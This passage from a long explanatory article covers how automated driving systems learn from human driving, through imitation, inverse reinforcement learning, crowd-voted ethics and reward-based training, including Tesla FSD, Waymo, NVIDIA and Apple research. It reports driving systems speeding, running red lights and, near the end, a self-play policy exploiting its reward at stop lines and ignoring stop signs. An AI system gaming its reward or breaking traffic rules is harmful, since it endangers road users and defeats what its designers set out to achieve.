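per hour, where E denotes the average over the other vehicles. This rate is lowest when v is the median speed, the standard that Tesla used in Study 8. With five vehicles per kilometre all doing 120 km/h where the limit is 100, a car that obeys the limit gets overtaken 100 times an hour. A car that keeps up never does, and each overtaking is a chance for someone to misjudge a gap.

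But the formula counts only encounters with other vehicles, which leaves out pedestrians, and it doesn't account for how hard a collision would be. A pedestrian crossing the road has almost no speed along it, so the difference in speed is roughly the car's full speed, and slowing the car reduces it. The argument is therefore weakest in 30 km/h zones, which cities create for people outside cars.

Automated cars that match the speed of traffic also affect that speed. If half the cars on a street are automated and copy the speed of the other half, the human drivers set the speed for everyone. If the automated cars kept to the limit instead, on a street with one lane each way, the cars behind them would have to slow down. The Swedish Transport Administration may have had this effect in mind when it wrote to the EU committee on 30 April. It warned that letting automated systems systematically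 exceed the limit "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits", according to Asharq Al-Awsat, and recommended a vote against approval unless Tesla removed the function.

Officials in countries that approved FSD have mostly defended it on other grounds. Those in Estonia, Denmark and Flanders pointed out that the driver must still obey the law. A driver who notices the speed can lower it, but this is a weak safeguard when the screen shows the wrong limit, because the driver then gets false information from the system they are supposed to check. In a letter to ministers in June, ETSC also objected that no public evidence supported RDW's claim that correct use of the system improves safety.

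Some drivers want a car that keeps up with traffic, and would switch off the driving system if it didn't. A system that strictly follows the rules can't prevent crashes if nobody uses it. But this argument depends on what customers will accept, so it would justify copying any offence that is popular enough.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

FSD commits some offences that few drivers do. NHTSA opened an investigation on 7 October 2025 into cars that drove through red lights or against the direction of traffic while FSD was on. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, 14 of them crashes or fires, with 23 people injured and none killed.

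In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction against a red light and then collided with another vehicle. At least some of the cars seem to have stopped completely, then set off while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. In other reports, cars turned into oncoming lanes, crossed a double yellow line while going straight, or tried to enter a road past wrong-way signs.

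Imitating bad drivers is a poor explanation for this. Hardly anyone waits at a red light and then drives straight across, so a network that predicted people well would hardly ever do it. Codevilla's cloned networks also ran many red lights, although they learned from a program rather than a careless person. A better explanation is that the system misidentified which signal applied to it, or responded to some cue that usually comes with a green light, such as the car alongside moving off. The repeated failures at Joppa suggest that something about that junction caused the error. More accurate copying would reduce these errors but not the rolling stops.

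NHTSA accepts that the driver of a supervised system is responsible for obeying traffic law, so it is also investigating whether FSD acts too suddenly for the driver to step in. Electrek reports that the investigation is still one step short of a recall demand.

A newer case concerns cars with no supervising driver. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are involved and lists four reports and no crashes. The petitioner supplied three video links. The review will decide whether to grant the petition and comes before any full investigation, so it does not yet establish how often the cars speed.

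### Giving way to some people more than others

Drivers also break rules unevenly. Haddad, Podnar and colleagues, in *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, studied more than 1,000 hours of video from two junctions in Austin, Texas. Trained analysts coded 20,995 pedestrian crossings and 3,124 encounters between a pedestrian and a vehicle. The researchers then estimated how likely a driver was not to give way where the law required it, with a model of the form

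P(driver fails to give way) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ))

Each x describes the pedestrian, the driver or the conditions, and each β measures how much that feature matters when the others stay the same. The strongest predictor of whether a driver gave way was whether the pedestrian was crossing against the rules. But drivers were also less likely to give way to pedestrians who were older, male, or Black or Brown. They gave way less often in the morning, and drivers of personal vehicles gave way less often than drivers of commercial ones.

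Black pedestrians also crossed against the rules more often, which could have produced a misleading racial gap in the raw counts. The model accounts for how each person crossed, so this doesn't easily explain the result. But the data come from only two junctions in one city, and something the analysts didn't record could account for part of the difference. Haddad and colleagues cite earlier field experiments that also found drivers yielded differently depending on the pedestrian's race.

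Suppose that drivers give way to 80 per cent of one group of pedestrians and 70 per cent of another. A network that minimises its prediction error will reproduce this gap if its input lets it tell the groups apart. A car that gave way to 80 per cent of both groups would be fairer, but its behaviour would be a less accurate prediction of what drivers do.

How much of this bias a system can copy depends heavily on its input. Bansal's ChauffeurNet received other road users as boxes in a drawing from above, which didn't show skin colour. An end-to-end network that works from camera images receives whatever details of a person's appearance the camera captures. A system given only boxes can still copy some of the bias, because slower movement can hint that a person is older.

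Leaving biased driving out of the training data might not be enough. In August 2026, researchers reported similar bias in language models and vision-language models, which had learned it from text and images rather than driving logs. Developers who start from such a model, hoping it will recognise a train or an escaped horse, may also import its bias, though the bias may not survive later training on driving. Johanna.be found that FSD was courteous to pedestrians, but an average over everyone can hide a difference between groups. To check for one, testers would have to compare how the same car treats different people in otherwise identical scenes.

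### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles. These must aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", rather than average ones, and to make the roads safer than they would be without them. A vehicle counts as self-driving under the Act only if it can also travel with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. A car that needs a person to watch the road doesn't count, so the standard doesn't cover a supervised system like Tesla's.

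The phrase "competent and careful driver" comes from the law on human drivers. In Britain, a person commits careless driving if their driving falls below what would be expected of such a driver. Courts don't base that standard on how most people drive. A driver who did 44 mph in a 30 mph zone gains nothing by proving that the median car was doing 45, and nor does a driver who rolled through a stop sign by showing that 95 per cent of drivers do the same.

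The careful and competent driver is an idealised person who is never tired, drunk or looking at a phone, but still has human eyesight and reaction times. Real traffic includes people who drive in all those states, and the average includes them too. The Act therefore requires a car to do more than faithfully copy the traffic, but does not require that it never crash.

The standard is harder to use in training than an average. Given enough recordings, a computer can estimate what share of drivers do each thing in a given scene. But recordings aren't labelled to show whether the driver was being careful and competent at that moment, and someone who meets the standard at a stop sign may not meet it at the next junction, so a person has to decide which moments qualify. This is easy for a stop sign, because a careful and competent driver stops. It is harder to decide whether that driver would cross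 a solid white line to give a wobbling cyclist more room, and two experienced examiners might well disagree.

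## Inferring what people value from what they decide

A driver who crosses a solid white line to give a wobbling cyclist more room wants both to get past and to keep the cyclist safe. A cloned policy learns the swerve without the reasons for it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers from people's actions the reward they seem to be pursuing, so that a car can pursue the same reward in its own way. In the economists' model, this means estimating the payoff function u, which Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assumed only people could supply.

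If this works, a car could drive better than the people it learned from. When a driver wants to stop before the crossing but brakes late, the recording shows late braking. A car that had inferred the driver's goal could brake in time. A reward may also carry over to new places better than habits do, since keeping away from pedestrians makes sense on any street.

### Working backwards from driving to reward

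Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the driving that earns the most. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the driving. In an early demonstration, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that they could drive competently but couldn't write down how much weight they gave to following distance, speed or staying in the middle lane. They assumed that a driver tries, not always successfully, to maximise a weighted sum

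R(s) = w · f(s) = w₁f₁(s) + … + w_k f_k(s)

where s is the situation at one moment. Each feature f describes something about it, such as whether the car has just hit another, and each weight w is how much that feature matters to the driver. Adding up the features over a whole drive, with later moments counting slightly less, gives a list of totals μ, and the drive is worth w · μ. Two policies with the same totals therefore earn the same reward, whatever the weights are.

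The computer begins with an arbitrary policy and calculates its totals. It then looks for the weights under which the human driver outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. Using reinforcement learning, it finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and looks for new weights. It stops when no weights give the human a lead of more than a small number ε. By then, some mixture of the policies (the car picks one at random at the start of each drive) has totals within ε of the human's, and so

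|w · μ(mixture) − w · μ(human)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(mixture) − μ(human)‖ ≤ ε

for any weights of length 1 or less. The car does about as well as the human by the human's own standards, even though nobody knows what they are.

Abbeel and Ng tested this on a simulated three-lane motorway. Their car always drove at 56 miles per hour, faster than the other traffic, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. The features were the car's position across the road and its distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including some that involved hitting other cars. The table shows three of these styles.

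| Style | Weight on collisions | Weight on middle lane | Weight on right lane | Time in collision, human (per cent) | Time in collision, learned policy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.234 | 0.049 | 0.058 | 11.7 | 13.3 |
| Stay in the middle lane, ignore other cars | 0.009 | 0.813 | −0.510 | 6.0 | 5.4 |

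The policies copied each style, and most of the weights make sense. The driver in the last row ignored other cars, but the weights inferred for that driver slightly reward hitting them. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee allows this because it covers the policy's performance, not the accuracy of the weights. The method also copies the human's faults, because it matches the human's feature totals. If speed were a feature and the human drove too fast, the car would too.

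### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Real drivers don't always choose the best option, even by their own standards. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for this by giving every path a probability,

P(path) = e^(w · f(path)) / Z(w)

where f(path) holds the feature totals along the path, and Z(w) is the sum of e^(w · f) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equally good paths are equally likely, and a path worth one unit more is e, or about 2.7, times as likely. Many probability distributions would match the drivers' average feature totals. This one has the maximum entropy, meaning that it favours no path more than the match requires.

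The computer looks for the weights that make the recorded trips most probable. At each step, it changes the weights in the direction

f(recorded) − Σ P(path) · f(path)

which is the drivers' average totals minus the totals that the current weights predict. If taxis covered eight miles of motorway on an average trip and the model predicted five, the computer would raise the weight on motorways. It stops when the two agree.

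Ziebart and colleagues used GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They described more than 300,000 stretches of road in the Pittsburgh area by 22 features, such as road type, speed, number of lanes and the turns between them. They learned the weights from a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403. Given the start and destination, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that always took the fastest route. It got at least 90 per cent of the route right on 53 per cent of trips, compared with 43 per cent for the fastest-route model. Travel time alone therefore explains most of the drivers' route choices, and the other features add a modest amount.

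This model covers which streets drivers take, not how they steer. It also treats every departure from the best route as random. If a driver always took the same slow turn out of habit, the model would represent the habit as a preference for that turn.

### One speed, two explanations

Ng and Russell (2000) showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that even a complete record of a driver who never makes mistakes doesn't reveal a unique reward. For example, if every outcome is worth zero, any way of driving is optimal. They proposed choosing the reward that most separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives, and Abbeel and Ng's search for the widest margin does something similar.

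Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling all the weights changes no decision. More varied recordings resolve some of the rest. For example, a driver who keeps right on one road may like the right-hand lane or may be about to turn off, and other trips will show which. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that when people make mistakes, some ambiguity may remain no matter how many recordings are added.

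Suppose that a driver always does 60 km/h on a road with a limit of 50. Let the cost of each kilometre, as the driver sees it, be

a/v + m · b · v²

where v is the speed, a is how much the driver values time, and b is the real danger. The number m is 1 if the driver judges the danger correctly and less than 1 if the driver underestimates it. The cost is lowest when

v³ = a / (2mb)

For a driver who chooses 60 instead of 50, the right-hand side must be larger by a factor of (60/50)³, or about 1.73. This driver may value time 73 per cent more than someone who chooses 50, or may value time equally but perceive only 58 per cent as much danger.

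Leaving the law aside, a car should do 60 for a driver who values time highly, but 50 for one who underestimates the risk, because that driver would choose 50 if they knew the danger. Recordings of the two drivers look the same. Rain that doubles the danger would slow both equally, because their speed depends only on a divided by m. We could estimate how much a driver values their time from the toll roads they pay to use, but that wouldn't tell us whether they underestimate the danger or know it and care less.

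### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R). For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because we can choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is. So without assumptions about how people err, observing how someone drives can't rule out any reward.

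Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. At least three absurd explanations of the driver at 60 are very simple by this measure.

| What the driver wants | How the driver chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Does 60 whatever the reward |
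| To do exactly what the driver does | Always picks the best action |
| To avoid exactly what the driver does | Always picks the worst action |

Each of these explanations needs only a description of the driver's behaviour and a few extra lines of code. Every explanation has to reproduce that behaviour, so none can be much shorter than these. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it would also have to specify how far the driver misjudges speed and how tiredness changes this, among other things. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the realistic explanation gives another that is about as simple but attributes the opposite values to the driver.

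Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the claims about the absurd explanations hold for any reasonable programming language. They only conjecture that the realistic explanation is longer, supporting this with evidence that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even in the same person from one occasion to the next.

Inverse reinforcement learning still works in practice because nobody searches through all possible planners. Ziebart's team assumed from the start that drivers are roughly rational. The values inferred depend heavily on that assumption, which recordings of driving can't confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and compare the problem to David Hume's point that describing how things are can't establish how they ought to be.

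### Assumptions about mistakes

People constantly infer each other's aims and often reach the same conclusions, so they must share some normative assumptions. If a driver scraped a wheel along the kerb while parking, nearly everyone would say it happened by accident. Researchers have tried several ways to give computers similar assumptions.

One approach is to adjust how rational the model assumes people are. A number β multiplies the reward in a formula like Ziebart's, so that people with a high β nearly always take the best option and people with a β of zero choose at random. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes estimating β before inferring the reward, and tests this on simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness. But β measures only how consistently someone chooses well, not the direction of their mistakes. The driver who does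 60 every day is very consistent, so the computer would probably estimate a high β and infer that the driver values time.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, had a computer learn people's biases as well as their values. In their simulations, this recovered more of the possible reward on average than assuming that people were perfectly rational or rational with random errors. Assuming perfect rationality did badly when the simulated people made random errors, though it sometimes did best when they didn't. By Armstrong and Mindermann's account, the method still works only if people are close to rational or the computer first studies them on tasks where it already knows what they want. Parking might be such a task, but it may not reveal how someone misjudges speed.

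A known bias can even make a person's values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole with rewards beyond it. A rational person keeps away whatever the rewards are, so their choice doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward. An observer who knows about the optimism learns which reward the person prefers, but one who doesn't may conclude that the person isn't afraid of holes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how far people may depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward is wrong. Applying these conditions to drivers would still require knowing how drivers depart from the models.

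The most direct solution is to tell the driver the real risk of doing 60 and ask whether they still want to. Answers have faults too, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed people's answers and people failed to notice their own biases. But answers still provide evidence missing from a recording of the driver's speed.

### How people drive and how they want to be driven

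In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) compared the two kinds of evidence. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen. In a later session, they rode parts of the route as passengers in a simulated automated car. It drove in four styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's and the student's own. The researchers didn't tell the students they would see their own driving, and disguised it by changing the scenery and smoothing the steering. They scored each style for defensiveness, using measures such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns.

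Overall, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. Depending on the task, between 80 and 93 per cent gave their top rating to the style they had called most like their own driving, but between 46 and 67 per cent had identified their own style wrongly. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they thought was theirs. The defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs correlated at only 0.40 with that of their actual driving.

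A car that learned from these students' driving would therefore have been more aggressive than most of them wanted. The students did know something about their own driving, since they were wrong less often than the 75 per cent expected from guessing among four styles. The high correlation may also mean that people claim the driving style they like as their own.

The study is small, and its main statistical test counted each student several times, which makes the result look firmer than it is. The simulator didn't move, so nobody felt the braking. The preference also depended on the task. When a slow car ahead forced a lane change, several students left more room than even the defensive car did, but then preferred less room than they had left. One said of their own driving that it left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

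People who want a gentler ride than their own driving provides aren't necessarily mistaken. Unlike a passenger, a driver knows when the car is about to brake and can change course. People may therefore want different things when driving and when riding, in which case recordings of their driving would accurately reflect only what they want as drivers. Basu and colleagues conclude that developers need more than demonstrations from users. Ratings are another kind of input, and Waymo already collects them for planned paths.

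### The Moral Machine

Passengers' preferences also leave out everyone outside the car. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) built a website to find out how people would trade some lives against others. Visitors chose which of two groups a car with failed brakes would kill. Each session had 13 such dilemmas, with characters that included children, elderly people, doctors, athletes, dogs and cats. The site collected 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories.

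The World Economic Forum (2018) reports that most people chose to spare law-abiding bystanders rather than jaywalkers. The results also suggested that people want cars to favour the young over the old, women over men and the rich over the poor. Awad's team found three large clusters of countries with different preferences, and these differences correlated with the countries' institutions and cultures.

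Few drivers ever face such a dilemma, but the underlying trade-off is more common. When a car overtakes a cyclist, the more room it leaves the cyclist, the closer it gets to oncoming traffic. Azim Shariff, one of the researchers, told Inside Science that the car's exact position will usually seem to raise no ethical question, but that over millions of such situations it determines whether more cyclists or more passengers die. He and his colleagues call this the statistical trolley problem, after the thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley towards one person to save five.

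### A vote by 1.3 million models

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned the survey into a system that could choose for a car. They used 18,254,285 of the decisions, from 1,303,778 people, and described each outcome by 23 features, including who dies, how many, and whether they were crossing legally. For each person, a computer found the weights β that best explained their choices, assuming that

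P(person prefers x to z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

Here x and z are the two outcomes, and Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the outcomes are equally good. This applies the idea behind Ziebart's formula to single choices, again with random errors.

A car can't consult 1.3 million models in a split second, so the researchers averaged the models' weights in advance. In an emergency, the car would pick the outcome that scores highest under the averaged model. Most common voting rules treat all voters alike, treat all options alike and never count extra support against an option. The researchers proved that, under any such rule, the highest-scoring outcome wins or ties if the averaged model describes the voters.

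In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model picked the same outcome as a simulated vote among the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time with two options, and 95.1 per cent with ten. Averaging therefore loses little, but these figures don't measure how well the system predicts real people, whose choices may differ from those of their models. In a test with artificial voters whose preferences the researchers knew, models based on 30 comparisons per voter picked the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time, but the real voters had made only about 14 comparisons each. Later research improved the predictions by sharing information between the voters' models.

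Averaging people's preferences has odd effects when they disagree. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) describes two people who both want fewer deaths, but one would rather sacrifice pedestrians and the other would rather sacrifice passengers. Suppose 60 per cent of voters give sparing pedestrians a weight of 1 and 40 per cent give it a weight of −1. The average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the car spares the pedestrians every time and the minority never gets its way.

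Now suppose the minority's weight is 2. The average becomes 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the car spares the passengers, although a simulated vote would still favour the pedestrians by 51 to 49. In this model, a larger weight means a person answers more consistently, not necessarily that they care more. A consistent minority can therefore outweigh a less consistent majority. The 98.2 per cent agreement suggests this seldom happened in the Moral Machine data.

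### Deciding at the wheel

People may choose differently on a website than they would in a car. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) put participants in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles drawn at random from objects, animals and people appeared ahead, one in each lane, and participants had to choose which to hit.

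The team fitted three models to the pooled choices. The first had a separate number for every pair of obstacles, the second gave each obstacle its own value, and the third gave one value to each category of obstacle. With ten obstacles, the first model would need 45 numbers and the second would need ten. The researchers concluded that simple models with one scale of values describe people's choices in these situations well. Since each person made only a few choices, the models describe the group rather than any one driver.

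Severe time pressure made the choices less consistent. The researchers argue that this favors letting software decide, since it can apply in milliseconds a policy that people took their time to work out. The inconsistency is also a reason not to learn emergency decisions from recordings of emergencies, in which drivers had even less time to think.

The effect of the setting seems to depend on the dilemma. For choices in traffic, *How does the method change what we measure?* found only minor differences between virtual reality and written questions. But Sütfeld and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants decided whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley and save five people. About 10 per cent chose to push when the dilemma was presented in writing, compared with up to 70 per cent in virtual reality. *Goodness behind a wheel* adds that such dilemmas are especially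 sensitive to wording.

What a choice appears to show also depends on the options offered. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the Moral Machine's format produced the apparent wish to treat lives unequally. Someone who thinks a car should ignore age still has to choose between an old man and a girl, and the survey records a preference about age either way. After several studies with a revised format, Bigman and Gray concluded that people don't want cars to favour some lives in this way. The survey has the same weakness as the recording of the driver at 60, because the value a computer infers from a choice depends on assumptions about why the person made it.

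### Can a vote justify a decision?

A model could predict people's verdicts perfectly even if those verdicts were wrong. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes this objection to research that uses the Moral Machine to infer how much value people place on different victims. A utilitarian could defend a choice because it produces the most good overall, but a number that summarises people's preferences may not measure that good, since people may have preferred an outcome for other reasons. Removing objectionable features such as race doesn't solve the problem, because designers are then making an ethical choice that didn't come from the data, and the result no longer accurately describes what people think.

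Noothigattu and colleagues reply that philosophers have disputed the right principles for centuries, but a car has to do something. They argue that if nobody can establish the correct answer, combining everyone's opinions is a reasonable way to decide. They also cite the argument that a group may judge better than any of its members because individual moral mistakes cancel out. They would use the vote only if every technical way of avoiding the crash had failed and the law didn't settle what to do. Designers could add ethical principles later, and the vote would then decide only the cases those principles left open.

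Averaging cancels out mistakes only if people make different ones. If most voters share a prejudice against the old, averaging a million votes preserves it, and Ziebart's formula would likewise treat a shared bad habit as a preference. The argument from fairness is stronger because it doesn't require the majority to be right. People who disagree about how much room to leave a cyclist may accept the result of a fair vote even when they lose. It is harder to ask this of people who lose because of their age or sex, since they would lose every time. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves question whether gender and profession should count.

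A fair procedure also needs suitable voters. Some of the same researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, on how to distribute donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom answered up to 100 questions. Models built from their answers predicted their choices about 90 per cent of the time. These voters knew the problem and had a stake in the result, whereas the Moral Machine's voters were visitors to a website, some of whom may have given the dilemmas little thought.

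Someone also has to decide which voters should count for which car before counting the votes, and the right choice is not obvious. A single worldwide average would overrule the majority in some countries, given the differences that Awad and colleagues found. If each country had its own average, a car might change whom it spares when it crosses a border.

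## Adding rewards and rules to human examples

Nearly everyone wants a car to stay on the road and avoid collisions, so a developer can write a reward for those two things and train on it directly, without inferring them from human driving. But a car rewarded only for avoiding collisions can get the maximum reward by staying parked. If the developer adds terms for progress, comfort, lane position, following distance and courtesy, the reward soon becomes as hard to write as the rules that imitation was supposed to replace.

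Combining imitation with reward-based training avoids some of this work. The policy has to stay close to human driving and earn reward for safe progress. The recordings show in detail what to do in ordinary traffic. Few of them contain a near-collision, but the reward still distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones in those situations.

### Waymo's combined objective

Waymo's ChauffeurNet had already added penalties for invented crashes to its copying loss, but its network didn't drive during training. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, let the policy drive in simulation and trained it to

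maximise over π: E[Σₜ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ · E[log π(a | s)]

The first part is the average total reward R that the policy collects when it drives. The number γ is a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. The second part, behaviour cloning, is higher when the policy gives more probability to what the human drivers did. The weight λ sets how much copying matters compared with reward.

The reward covered only two things. If d is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, the collision term is

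min(d − 1, 0)

which is zero at a metre or more and −0.6 at 40 centimetres. The other term starts to count when the car comes within a metre of the road's edge and falls no lower than −2. The researchers left traffic lights, lane choice and comfort to imitation.

The researchers used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. To find the hard segments, they trained a separate model to predict in which ones one of Waymo's planners would crash or nearly crash. The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest tenth of segments. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of segments with a failure, meaning that the car collided with something or left the road.

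| Training | Hardest 1 per cent | Hardest 10 per cent | All segments | Distance covered, compared with the human (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 3.64 | 98 |
| Imitation while driving in simulation | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.45 | 97 |
| Reward only | 4.33 | 4.11 | 5.60 | 71 |
| Cloning and reward | 2.59 | 2.01 | 2.81 | 88 |

(The third column comes from different recordings, which is presumably why some of its figures are higher than those for the hard segments.)

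On the hardest 1 per cent of segments, the combination of imitation and reward failed 38 per cent less often than the better imitation method. Across all segments it failed slightly more often, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Reward was most useful where examples were scarce, as the researchers had expected. Some of the gain may have come from slower driving, because a car that covers less ground in ten seconds has fewer chances to hit something. Lu and colleagues found that a small extra reward for progress made the car drive faster without many more failures, while a large one made it less safe.

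With reward alone, the car swerved and accelerated abruptly. It also covered only 71 per cent of the human's distance.

The researchers then sorted 40 failures of the combined policy and 40 of the better imitation method by type. The combined policy clipped other objects half as often and left the road twice instead of eight times. But seven of its crashes came from straying into another lane or merging badly, compared with none for the imitation policy, and the reward included nothing about lanes. In another 15 cases, compared with six for imitation, a simulated vehicle hit the car because the vehicle was following a recorded track and could not react.

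### Alpamayo: imitation first, then reward

Newer systems often train a policy by imitation and then improve it with reward. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on an early version of its reasoning model Alpamayo, describes this process in detail. The model first learned to predict paths from recorded driving. It then trained on 700,000 clips paired with short explanations of why the driver slowed down, stopped or steered around something. People wrote some of the explanations, after discarding clips of illegal or unsafe driving, and AI models wrote others.

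In the reinforcement learning stage, the model produces several explanations and six-second plans for the same scene. Each gets a reward r, and training compares it with the group's average r̄:

A = r − r̄

If four plans earn 2, 4, 4 and 6, the average is 4, so training makes the last plan more likely and the first less likely. Meanwhile, a penalty discourages the model from moving far from its imitation-trained version. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

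KL(p ∥ q) = Σₐ p(a) · log(p(a) / q(a))

The penalty is zero when p and q are identical. Without it, the model could exploit flaws in the reward and forget how people drive.

The reward has three parts. A large reasoning model grades the explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference. A simple program checks whether the plan matches the explanation. The third part penalises collisions, jerky movement and distance from the human driver's path, so the reward partly encourages imitation. NVIDIA added the parts one at a time to a small version of the driving model.

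| Training | Distance from recorded path (metres) | Grade for reasoning | Match between reasoning and plan (0 to 1) | Close encounters (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9 |
| With reward for reasoning | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8 |
| With reward for reasoning and matching | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2 |
| With all three | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7 |

As with Waymo's lane errors, NVIDIA's rewards mainly improved what they measured. When NVIDIA rewarded only the explanations, they improved but matched the driving less well. Close encounters fell only slightly until NVIDIA penalised unsafe paths, then dropped to about half the original rate.

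At this stage the model only proposed plans for recorded scenes, so it couldn't practise recovering from its own errors. In 2026, NVIDIA released AlpaGym, which lets a model learn by driving in the AlpaSim simulator. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* adds that the simulated traffic can now react to the car. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits*, published on 10 November 2026, reports that this kind of training improved the driving of Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model small enough to run in a car, by 48.9 per cent over the best version trained without it.

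*Lao Siji* (2026) started with the network from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and further trained 5 per cent of its weights in reconstructed scenes. The network's score on 433 AlpaSim scenes rose from 0.377 to 0.907. Its score on a different benchmark, Odyssey, also rose, from 11.2 to 49.4, so the network had learned more than how to do well in one simulator.

The mix of remaining failures also changed. In every model not trained in the simulator, scenes lost to sideways errors outnumbered front collisions by at least 2.5 to 1. In *Lao Siji* the two were about equal, at 16 and 15. This is consistent with compounding error, since a policy trained to recover from drift should lose fewer scenes to it.

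A planner can score well and still have a serious gap. *AXE* (2026) describes a planner trained by imitation and then with rewards in AlpaSim. It chooses among 8,192 paths by predicting how well each one avoids collisions, stays on the road, makes progress and resembles human driving. Its learned scores do not account for the state of traffic lights, and its developers warn that it can drive through a red light.

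### Driving without human examples

All these systems start with human driving and use reward to correct it. A developer can also use reward without human examples. In *self-play*, a policy trains by reinforcement learning among copies of itself. As the policy improves, the traffic around it improves too, which makes the practice harder without anyone designing new scenarios.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, did this at Apple with a simulator called GIGAFLOW. It ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One network with six million weights controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. The road users covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one machine with eight processors.

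The road users earned reward for reaching their destinations, avoiding collisions and keeping to the middle of the lane, and lost it for running red lights or stop signs and for accelerating harshly. The researchers varied the weights at random, so some drivers were cautious, others tended to run red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. Each road user had access to its own weights but not anyone else's, and had to be ready for all of these styles.

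The resulting policy beat the best specialised systems on three benchmarks (CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax) without training on any of them. Evidently a system can learn to drive well without copying people, at least in simulation. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it caused only five that it could have avoided. Their judgement may be generous, but even the full count is 0.4 per cent of scenes.

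That policy receives the positions of other road users rather than camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) used such a policy as the expert in DAgger to train a camera-based network, so no person had to supply the corrections. On the HUGSIM benchmark, the network scored 14.6 points higher than one trained by cloning.

Self-play shifts the effort from collecting recordings to designing rewards. GIGAFLOW's reward needed nine terms, each tuned separately. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a policy for Tartu, Estonia, that was built on the same ideas but fell short of GIGAFLOW's results. The policy exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs, and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. The last fault is unsurprising, since the policy trained only with copies of itself.

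### Half an hour of human driving

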